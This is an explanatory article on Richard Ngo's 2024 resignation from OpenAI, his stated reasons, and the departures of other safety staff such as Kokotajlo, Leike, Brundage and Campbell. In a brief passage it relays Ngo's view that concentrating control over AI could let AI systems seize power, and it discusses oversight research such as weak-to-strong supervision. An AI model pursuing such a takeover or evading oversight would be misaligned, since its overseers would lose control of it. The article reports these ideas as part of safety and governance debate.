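# Richard Ngo's Resignation from OpenAI in November 2024: His Note, His Reasons and the Reactions

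## Ngo's work at OpenAI and the twelve months before he left

Richard Ngo, an AI safety and governance researcher, worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024. On 13 November 2024 he told his colleagues in a Slack message that he was leaving, and he posted the same text on X. He wrote that he still had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which made it harder for him to trust that his work there would benefit the world in the long term.

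OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Ngo finds the term loose, and has proposed grading AI systems by the longest tasks on which they can match a person, from ten seconds of work to a month. His work has moved between alignment, the research problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and AI governance, the study and design of the rules, institutions and company practices that steer AI development. Both stem from a concern with existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

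### An in-house futurist

Ngo grew up in Vietnam and New Zealand, studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and took a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge. He then became a research engineer on the AGI safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast. At DeepMind he worked with Jan Leike, who also later moved to OpenAI, on early forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns from people's judgements of its behaviour. Ngo told the physicist Steve Hsu in a 2026 interview for the podcast *Manifold* that the systems then were simulated robots that hopped about or tried to find their way through mazes.

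Ngo left DeepMind before he had an offer from OpenAI. Since joining DeepMind, he had found people more confused than he expected about what AGI meant and what the arguments for existential risk rested on, and he went back to Cambridge to think about these questions. He spent a year there on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning, comparing the development of AI with the evolution of human intelligence, then left to join OpenAI in 2021. He co-wrote "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", a paper on how systems trained by current methods could come to pursue goals that conflict with human interests. He also designed AGI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used introductory course. Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, mentioned the course alongside Ngo's work on governance and forecasting at OpenAI.

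Ngo was formally a governance researcher. His manager was Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser for AGI readiness, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. Ngo told Hsu that he had been "a futurist at OpenAI", a role he called pretty weird. Sam Altman, the chief executive, contacted him on Facebook because he wanted someone in the company to think about where the technology was heading. Altman had previously employed Michael Page as a futurist and has since given the title to Josh Achiam. Ngo doubts that the post would have existed without Altman's personal interest in it.

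Ngo and Altman met fairly regularly. Ngo had few of the usual pressures to produce a particular kind of research and, in his words, "a lot of intellectual freedom". He thought he could hardly have had such a role at DeepMind, which at the time cared more about academic credentials and wanted its researchers to have doctorates. OpenAI's staff struck him as weirder, more open to strange ideas and readier to take AGI seriously. The account of how Altman recruited him comes only from Ngo's recollection. If it is right, few employees can have had a better chance to ask Altman what was going on, yet Ngo still left with unanswered questions.

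Ngo did not name any event in his note. Three controversies at OpenAI fall within the twelve months he wrote about, and important parts of each were still publicly unexplained when he resigned. He may have meant any of them, or something that outsiders never heard of. Several of his closest colleagues also left during the same year.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board kept control, including of the new commercial arm. Most of the directors were independent and held no shares. The design was meant to let people without a financial stake overrule the business for the sake of the mission.

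On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. The directors said in an announcement that day that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities (OpenAI, 2023), but they gave no example. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as chairman at the same time.

OpenAI agreed to take Altman back on 21 November, less than a week after his removal. More than 700 of its 770 employees had called for his reinstatement, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and two independent members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on with two new members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. In the messages to staff that OpenAI released on Altman's return, Taylor promised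 an independent review of what had happened.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out that review. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, though not the report itself. The lawyers found that the old board had accurately stated its reasons in its announcement. They also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but in haste, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the board's decision to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety and security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners.

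The summary ruled out several causes of the dispute, but it remained unclear why the directors had stopped trusting Altman, as 9to5Mac (2024) pointed out at the time. Toner gave some details in a podcast in May 2024, including that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. When Ngo resigned, four days before the anniversary of the dismissal, OpenAI itself had still not said which of Altman's statements had been less than candid.

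Witnesses gave more detail under oath in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the company to trial over its turn towards profit. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that she had been concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever said he had been weighing his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal. McCauley described a "toxic culture" in which others copied dishonest behaviour, and growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board really oversaw the commercial arm, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. All three had broken with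 Altman by then, so their testimony gives only one side, but it supplies some of the detail missing from the board's 2023 statement that he was not "consistently candid".

### The exit contracts

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company or even admit that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. Piper thought this equity was likely worth millions of dollars, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

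The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) wrote in *OpenAI Fallout*, a long commentary on Piper's documents, that everyone had signed the agreement until the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and that those who had signed could not tell anybody. OpenAI gave some leavers seven days to sign, although their original contracts had allowed sixty, and discouraged at least one from consulting a lawyer. It extended the deadline when people pushed back. When employees objected to the threat to cancel their equity, the company threatened instead to shut them out of future tender offers, which are sales that a private company organises so that staff can sell their shares. Without access to these sales, an OpenAI stake was of little practical use.

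Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Days later Piper published more documents that made his claim of ignorance hard to accept. Altman had signed the incorporation documents that gave the company its power over departing employees' equity, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the restrictive agreements. OpenAI's leaders said they had noticed the problem in February and begun to fix it in April, but Piper found the old language in papers dated 29 April. Signing a document does not prove that someone read the clause, but Mowshowitz thought it implausible that the executives had not known, because terms this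 unusual do not get into a company's founding papers by accident.

OpenAI backed down on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company told former employees it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, and released them from their non-disparagement terms unless the promise had been mutual. It also promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress. If OpenAI kept that promise, the papers Ngo received in November did not contain the clause. Mowshowitz argued that a message saying OpenAI did not intend to enforce a contract was weaker than a new contract, and objected that the company had said nothing about tender offers. OpenAI addressed the second complaint in June, when it promised current and former staff equal treatment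 in share sales.

Ngo was at OpenAI at the time, and he told Hsu that the staff argued about the contracts. Some of his colleagues said that terms like these were fairly normal for a hedge fund. Others answered that OpenAI was not trying to be a hedge fund and was supposed to hold itself to very high standards. Mowshowitz also suggested that if former employees had been free to speak when the board dismissed Altman the previous November, the dismissal might have lasted. This conjecture shows why people who cared about the board's power also cared about the contracts.

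By November 2024 OpenAI had changed the terms without explaining how they came about or who had approved them knowing what they meant. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works for its rival Anthropic, later accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the terms. Markov made the accusation in a declaration for Musk's lawsuit, and OpenAI did not comment directly on it. His job at Anthropic is some reason for caution, but he also had a financial reason not to help Musk, since much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and he stood to lose if Musk won.

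### The plan to become a for-profit company

In late September 2024, less than two months before Ngo resigned, news outlets reported that OpenAI was preparing to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Since 2019, the commercial arm had been a partnership with capped profits for investors, and the nonprofit had been its controlling shareholder. NBC San Diego later summarised the plan as turning the commercial arm into an ordinary investment and spinning the nonprofit out as an independent entity. The nonprofit status had helped draw some staff to OpenAI. Brundage wrote in 2019 that it was part of what attracted him, and that he had accepted the commercial arm only after looking into the safeguards around it.

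When Ngo left, OpenAI had not published the terms on which its nonprofit would give up control. Outsiders could not tell what the nonprofit would receive in return, or what would happen to the company's charter, in which OpenAI had promised to put safety research first and to avoid a race to AGI. The board did not explain its reasoning publicly until the end of December.

On 11 April 2025, Ngo and eleven other former employees, including Markov, asked the judge in Musk's case for permission to file a brief against the restructuring. They cited the "merge-and-assist" promise in OpenAI's charter, which said that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. The signatories argued that shareholders in control of the company would instead push it to race ahead and perhaps cut corners on safety. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees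 say Sam Altman misled them* quotes the passage. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that the commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' returns.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, denied the former employees leave to file their brief. She wrote in a footnote, reproduced in the forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*, that the brief made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her. Ngo's signature is good evidence of what he thought about the restructuring in April 2025, but weaker evidence of what he had in mind when he resigned five months earlier, when far less about the plan was public.

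OpenAI later revised the plan. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation and owns about a quarter of it.

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. On 18 May, a nine-person jury found after two hours that he had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) cites the verdict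 form, which shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline and did not rule on the accusations. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

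## The farewell note and Ngo's later account of his reasons

When Ngo posted his message on X, he asked people to read it more literally than most resignation notes, because he had tried to write only things he straightforwardly believed. Mowshowitz (2024) reproduced the request and the full note in *AI #90*, an issue of his regular roundup of AI news. The request gives readers a reason to take Ngo's wording seriously, but he could still have left a good deal out.

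### What Ngo told his colleagues

Ngo wrote that he would leave that Friday, 15 November. His note began with Miles Brundage, his manager for the previous three years, who had left three weeks earlier. Ngo wrote that after Brundage's departure it felt like a natural time for him to move on as well. This explains the timing better than the motive. Ngo had an unusual job, and losing the manager who had overseen it may have removed a reason to stay, but he did not write that Brundage's exit had changed his opinion of the company.

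"There was no single main driver of my decision," Ngo wrote, as quoted by DatacenterDynamics. He said unanswered questions had weakened his trust in the value of his work there. He also wanted to develop his ideas more publicly, in several directions and with a wider range of collaborators.

Ngo planned to spend the next few months on what he called "mostly-independent" research into AI governance and theoretical alignment, the more conceptual and mathematical side of the alignment problem. He would then decide what to do next. He was not looking for another job straight away, but he was keen to talk to people with a broad view of either field.

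In the note, Ngo wrote that he had "really enjoyed" his time at OpenAI despite the ups and downs, and he praised the people he had worked with. He said his work had included forecasting, governance, threat modelling (working out how AI systems could cause harm) and the model specification, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

He then turned to OpenAI's mission, partly for the benefit of newer staff. He wrote that it was hard to convey how "insanely ambitious" the company had been when it set out to make AGI go well. The "making AGI" part of the mission seemed to him well on track, but he and others had slowly come to see that helping with the "go well" part in a "robustly positive way" was much harder, above all where existential risks were concerned. A robustly positive contribution here means one that still helps if the future turns out differently than expected.

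Ngo gave two causes for the difficulty. He said it is inherently hard to form a strategy for the future, and that the scale of what AGI might bring can amplify people's "biases, rationalizations, and tribalism", including his own.

At the end of the note, Ngo told his colleagues that he expected the stakes to keep rising. He hoped they would handle their part, and OpenAI's, with "integrity, thoughtfulness, and clarity around when and how decisions actually serve the mission". Transformer called this a plea. He had just told the same readers that he could not get answers about the past year, and the word "actually" suggests he thought some decisions might serve the mission only in name. He accused nobody, though, and a departing employee could write the same words simply as a good wish.

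### Distrust of OpenAI and doubt about helping anywhere

Ngo's unanswered questions and his difficulty contributing were different reasons for leaving and call for different remedies, though it is easy to merge them into a single complaint that OpenAI had become unsafe.

The questions were about OpenAI, so better answers or a move to another employer might have settled them. Ngo would have faced the difficulty of helping in a robust way at any other laboratory, because the future is just as hard to predict at Anthropic or DeepMind, and people there have biases too. Someone who distrusts his employer but is confident in his work has good reason to take the same work elsewhere, whereas doubts about the work itself are a reason to change it, perhaps without leaving. Ngo planned to change both his employment and his work, with no new employer and a turn towards theory.

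The two may also have reinforced each other. When nobody can be sure which kinds of safety work help, more depends on the judgement and honesty of the people who use the results. Ngo's work included forecasts and advice, and OpenAI's leaders would decide how to use them. He did not make this connection in the note, but it would explain why he wrote about whether he could trust the effects of his own work.

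In his 2026 interview with Hsu, Ngo gave an example of how well-meant work on AI risk can backfire. People who worry about AI often talk to officials about bioweapons, because that danger is easy to grasp. Concentrating control over AI in a few hands makes sense if the main fear is that terrorists will use it to build such weapons. But it may be exactly the wrong thing to do if the main fear is that AI systems will take over, because it puts all the power in one place for them to seize.

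He was also sceptical about some of the laboratories' safety research. He thought much of the work on scalable oversight, which tries to extend human supervision to systems too capable for people to check unaided, was not very principled. One of his examples was OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalisation, which used a weaker model to supervise a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. Ngo said it was hard to see how this work could have led to much progress even if it had achieved its aims. His criticism of this research direction did not depend on whether OpenAI's leaders were candid.

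Ngo told the interviewers that his idea of how to help had also changed. He said that people who face a problem this large tend to hand it to somebody more competent or hope that the government will step in. He had once written papers partly to spread ideas to people who might be able to act on them, and had since moved towards working on the problem directly. He did not say when this change happened. The note shows that he already doubted his ability to contribute in November 2024, but he may have reached this diagnosis of what had gone wrong later.

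### Leadership and safety policies

The clearest later statement about why Ngo left is probably in a forum comment from early 2025. On 27 January, Shlegeris (2025) posted *Ten people on the inside*, which considered what a handful of worried employees could achieve at an AI company that took little interest in the risk of its systems pursuing the wrong goals. In the discussion under the post, readers disagreed about whether people had left OpenAI over its safety policies, and one told another that they had read Ngo's message very differently.

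A former OpenAI employee then replied that "OpenAI leadership being untrustworthy" had been a significant factor in their decision to leave, but "OpenAI having bad safety policies" had not. The commenter was probably Ngo, since the reply came straight after the dispute about his message and cleared it up. This is not certain, because the same discussion mentioned several other people who had left, including Brundage and Daniel Kokotajlo.

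To illustrate the distinction, the commenter said that OpenAI ought to take a few concrete measures, most clearly better security, but that these had not prompted the resignation. If they had, the commenter would have tried harder to find out what security OpenAI already had, and would have raised specific objections inside the company before leaving. This is a fair test of motive, because people who resign over a particular policy usually know what the policy is and have tried to change it.

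The commenter was also unsure which policies would help, and wrote that many of the policies safety advocates had pushed for, including the commenter's own past proposals, had been "mostly kayfabe", a professional wrestling term for keeping up a staged pretence. Such policies could still be valuable for showing that a company was willing to give something up for safety, even if they did little to reduce the danger directly. This uncertainty is similar to what Ngo wrote in his note about how hard it is to contribute robustly.

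A company can answer a complaint about weak security by improving its security, but it can't answer distrust of its leaders in the same way, because those leaders decide whether to keep the improvement once it becomes expensive. An employee could think OpenAI's testing was reasonable for the time and still not trust the people in charge of it.

The disagreement was partly about terminology. The commenter accepted that someone might reasonably call a rule against non-disparagement agreements a safety policy, but preferred to call it lab governance, or perhaps a "meta-level safety policy". Under the broader definition, safety policies did play a part in the decision to leave, but the commenter's complaint would still have been about how OpenAI's leaders used their power rather than which tests the company ran on its models.

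If the comment is Ngo's, he went from telling colleagues in November that he had unanswered questions to calling the leadership untrustworthy within a few months. He may already have thought so and chosen gentler words for people he liked and was about to leave, or his view may have hardened after he left. The comment supports the first explanation, because it describes untrustworthiness as a factor in his decision to leave. It also fits the note, in which Ngo mentioned no safety measure that OpenAI had failed to take.

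### The brief against the restructuring

In April 2025 Ngo signed a more formal criticism, the brief in Musk's lawsuit. NBC San Diego lists Kokotajlo, Steven Adler and Jacob Hilton among the other signatories. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request to submit it on their behalf. They offered the brief to oppose the dismissal of Musk's claims, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025).

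Their main argument was that if the nonprofit agreed to a change that took away its controlling role, this "would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). They also argued that such a change would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments. In Goldman's summary, the former employees accused the company of betraying the mission that had drawn them to it.

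The two arguments depend on each other, because the nonprofit's control gave those commitments force. Without it, the commitments might remain in writing while the people who controlled the company had other obligations. OpenAI's assurance that the nonprofit would remain did not resolve this objection, because a nonprofit can survive as a wealthy charity without controlling anything.

Ngo's note had not mentioned the restructuring, and the twelve people who signed the brief may have had different reasons for doing so. The brief's case against the restructuring does not depend on anyone's opinion of Altman, since a nonprofit would still lose control by giving it to an honest chief executive. But the argument must have seemed more urgent to anyone who already distrusted the leadership.

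### Altman's two modes and the standard for his job

Ngo talked about Altman at more length in the interview with Hsu. Altman had been an early investor in one of Hsu's companies, and Hsu described him as a pretty straight talker. Ngo replied that Altman "has a very earnest mode and he has a Machiavellian mode", and is so good at both that people are surprised, and sometimes shocked, when he switches. Ngo thought it was hard to explain what had happened at OpenAI without knowing how earnest Altman could be, and that people who had seen that side of him were less prepared for the other.

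Ngo said he was not hinting at anything private, and that anyone could see what he described in the public record of OpenAI's dramas. His answer therefore gives his opinion of Altman but no new evidence about what Altman did. It is also kinder than the word "untrustworthy", since it allows that Altman often means what he says. But colleagues may find it harder to decide how far to rely on someone who is sometimes sincere than on someone who never is.

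Hsu objected that nobody can run a university or a startup without sometimes being Machiavellian, even with entirely altruistic goals. Ngo thought this was "somewhat true", but said he had struggled with what standard to apply. He was unsure whether the head of an AGI company needs to be only about as ethical as the median chief executive or much more ethical, but leaned towards the higher standard. He argued that if these executives believe they are on their way to an extremely large amount of power, it is reasonable to hold them to a standard that matches it.

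Ngo suspected that fewer and fewer people believed the executives were only promoting their companies and did not really expect to change the world. He admitted that there was no good group to compare the executives with, but suggested wartime generals or political leaders who knowingly take on a very large responsibility. Hsu suggested the president of the United States, who can order a nuclear attack at any time. Ngo thought the president's burden was probably a bit heavier than Altman's.

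OpenAI's staff had disagreed about the same question during the dispute over the exit contracts. That disagreement may explain why Ngo could find the leadership untrustworthy while others saw the same events and stayed. Someone who judges OpenAI as an ordinary ambitious company may see hard bargaining and some evasive answers, while a person who expects it to build a technology that affects all of humanity will hold it to a higher standard and take an unanswered question more seriously.

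### Why more safety-minded companies also move faster

Later in the interview Ngo was asked which lab's leader he would choose to win the race to AGI. He began by saying that each new AGI company had taken the technology more seriously than the last and had claimed to care more about safety. He thought the claims were true in some measurable ways. OpenAI put more effort into safety per employee than DeepMind, and maybe more overall, and Anthropic put in more than OpenAI. But taking AGI seriously also made each company "much better at pushing the frontier", which Ngo called "a rough trap".

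He answered the question with some reluctance, choosing Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who "was here first" and struck him as the most normal and least single-minded of the leaders. He also said it would probably have been better for Musk to do nothing about AI than to help found OpenAI.

The pattern could explain the contrast in the farewell note, where Ngo observed only that OpenAI was succeeding at making AGI while making it go well had proved harder. He later proposed that the same conviction drives both efforts, because people who believe AGI is close and dangerous are also the most motivated to build it, and they know what to aim for. If he is right, a safety researcher who joins the most careful company may help it pull ahead.

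Three companies are a small sample for a general rule, and Ngo gave no figures for their spending. The newer companies also started with better methods and could raise far more money, which could explain much of their speed regardless of their beliefs about AGI. His account fits his decision not to move straight to a rival laboratory in 2024, but he gave it more than a year after he left and may have arrived at it afterwards.

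His remarks about independent research raise a similar doubt. The note had mentioned only the next few months, but in 2026 he told Hsu that he would like to stay independent "ideally indefinitely", because institutions shape what people think about even when the pressure is subtle. He said that tenured professors can in theory study whatever they like, yet somehow keep working on the same things as before. He wanted enough distance to think "the unpublishable thoughts" for long enough that they led to publishable ones. Given the freedom he had enjoyed at OpenAI, this was probably not a complaint about his job there. He was also willing to give up his independence, since he accepted a research post later that year, though the organisation withdrew its offer.

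### Caution and the fear of Altman's anger

In a LessWrong discussion in the summer of 2026, Ngo recalled many occasions when people at OpenAI had urged others to be more careful, so as not to waste their political capital. He had come to think that these people were mostly just scared of making Altman angry. In a message he published there, he also recalled a recurring worry at OpenAI about being held responsible for what one's allies might say.

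This is closer to first-hand evidence about the company than anything he told Hsu about Altman's character. But Ngo described no particular occasion, and he was guessing at other people's motives. He was also defending his outspokenness about politics at the time, against readers who thought he should be more careful, and the story helped his case. A colleague who advised caution at OpenAI might remember the advice as ordinary prudence.

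In the same discussion, Ngo wrote that people who worry about AI risk are reluctant to examine how incentives and power distort their own thinking, and that he had recently made the same mistake. He had already warned his colleagues about rationalisation in November 2024, and had included himself in that warning. In 2026 he added an example from OpenAI, in which employees described fear of the chief executive as strategy. If he remembers it correctly, some of the people best placed to ask Altman difficult questions had a reason to keep quiet.

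## How other people who left OpenAI in 2024 explained themselves

Ngo resigned near the end of a year in which OpenAI lost much of its safety staff. Transformer listed a dozen other safety-minded employees who had left or announced they were leaving, and Rosie Campbell, another of Brundage's colleagues, followed about two weeks after Ngo. Most of them said little in public about why, but Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike, Brundage and Campbell wrote enough to be compared with Ngo, and they gave quite different reasons.

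### Daniel Kokotajlo's loss of confidence

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and quit in April 2024. In his profile on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI risk, he says he left the company after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He also told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", according to Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024).

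Kokotajlo gave a fuller explanation on 4 June, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*. He had joined hoping that OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, "but OpenAI never made this pivot". He told the New York Times that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had claimed to agree but little had changed.

Kokotajlo also refused to sign the exit contract, although he expected this to cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise OpenAI later mattered more. A sacrifice that large is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still have been mistaken about the company.

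On the day of his statement, he and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter about whistleblowing. They asked the companies to stop punishing criticism about risks and to let staff take their concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Joshua Achiam, a colleague, objected that the letter's proposals would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they saw fit. He added that employees had always been free to worry about AGI in public.

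Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. He wrote that he had "much love and respect" for his former colleagues at OpenAI. He told Goldman, for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), that he had learned useful things there and had probably made a positive difference. He regretted not leaving sooner. He had begun to think about leaving before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and said the outcome of that fight "sort of sealed the deal".

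### Jan Leike and the end of the Superalignment team

Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spread over four years. On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced he was leaving, and Leike posted "I resigned" the same day, according to Fortune (2024).

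Leike explained himself on X three days later. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for a long time, until they "finally reached a breaking point". His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. He wanted OpenAI to put far more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. News reports, including Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), most often quoted his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His farewell was the harshest, but he also praised his team and urged the people who stayed to change the culture. Later that month he joined Anthropic to continue his alignment research.

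Six other people who knew the team's work supported his complaint, telling Kahn that Superalignment never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

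The promise was vague from the beginning. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it would get the computing power in equal yearly parts or mostly in the fourth year. In May 2024, OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years to provide it. It could no longer argue this once it dissolved the team, unless it meant to count alignment work done elsewhere in the company.

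Kahn's sources also disagreed about when the team's trouble getting computing power started. Five said that access got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, which Sutskever had voted for. Sutskever never returned to work afterwards, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, the shortage is harder to see as a punishment for Sutskever's vote, though OpenAI would have been neglecting its promise for even longer.

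After Leike's resignation, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. It told Axios that it was integrating their work more deeply into its research teams, and that the change had begun "weeks ago". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on the team while on leave from his university, confirmed that OpenAI was splitting it up and merging it into other teams. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that Leike's resignation had shocked him. Google and Meta had also dispersed safety teams, arguing that the work should happen throughout the company. Critics answered that a dedicated team can more easily secure resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment had struggled to secure resources even while it existed.

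Altman replied that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do" and that OpenAI was committed to doing it. The next day Greg Brockman posted a longer answer from both of them. They thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI was willing to delay releases until they met its safety standards. They emphasised rigorous testing and learning from experience, which Kahn interpreted as a preference for testing current models over theoretical work on future ones. Leike had complained about how the company divided its resources, but they did not mention the promised 20%.

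Sutskever's farewell was much more positive. He wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" and that he would miss everyone dearly. He soon founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. His farewell is probably weak evidence of what he thought of OpenAI, because his stated confidence is hard to reconcile with his vote to dismiss Altman or his 2026 testimony, and because he wrote it while OpenAI was still using its old exit contracts.

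### How many of the safety staff had left

By August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff focused on the long-term risks of AGI had left. He told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. He did not think the people who left had coordinated their exits: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

Kokotajlo estimated his figures from his time at the company and his contacts there. Goldman named ten of those who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman and several former members of Superalignment. Transformer's list adds others, such as William Saunders, Pavel Izmailov and Kokotajlo, which brings the number of publicly named departures close to the fourteen he described. His starting figure of 30 is less certain. Superalignment alone had about 25 members in May, so the figure leaves room for few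 people from other teams. A broader definition of AGI safety would give a larger total and perhaps a smaller share of departures. The estimate also excludes people working on the safety of existing products. Kokotajlo said that some former members of Superalignment were still doing similar work in other teams.

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune before the magazine published the estimate on 26 August. The next day, Fortune added a statement from a spokesperson, who said the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate". OpenAI had given the New York Times a nearly identical statement about the whistleblowing letter in June. OpenAI did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or offer its own.

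Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone's motives, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AGI risk and said that the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what the company allowed. Two months later, Brundage cited limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving.

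### Miles Brundage and the end of the AGI Readiness team

Brundage announced his resignation on 23 October 2024, after more than six years at OpenAI. He had led its policy research and then the AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted to influence AI from outside the industry.

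OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed what it published, that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's own rules, but said "for me the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased, since people rightly question policy proposals from a company with money at stake. He had already told the executives and the board most of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He could not say which of these reasons mattered most.

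In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the rest of the world was unprepared too. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. He was describing the situation in 2024, and thought that whether the company was on course to be ready in time was a separate and more complicated question. He thought recent additions to the board were steps in the right direction.

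Brundage called his role at OpenAI "essentially my dream job" and still recommended working there to many or most people who had the chance. He thought safety and security work at OpenAI was especially valuable, but that some policy research was better done outside the company. He planned to start or join a nonprofit for research and advocacy on AI policy.

An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We fully support Miles' decision to pursue his policy research outside industry," according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. The company added that independent research would give him a chance to have a wider impact. After Leike's resignation, by contrast, OpenAI's leaders had needed to defend their whole approach to safety.

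Brundage also announced that OpenAI was breaking up his team, AGI Readiness. The economists moved to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members went to various teams. Brundage was working with Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team whose job was to promote OpenAI's mission. In early 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had reassigned the team's seven employees. Brundage did not list the end of AGI Readiness among his reasons for leaving, but it was central to Campbell's.

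### Rosie Campbell and the work that no longer had a place

Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for outside developers who used its models, and later worked closely with Brundage on policy research. She announced her resignation at the end of November 2024 in a Slack message that she also published. With Brundage gone and AGI Readiness dissolved, she believed she could pursue the mission more effectively elsewhere. She could no longer see a place inside the company for her work on subjects such as tests for dangerous capabilities and whether AI systems might be sentient.

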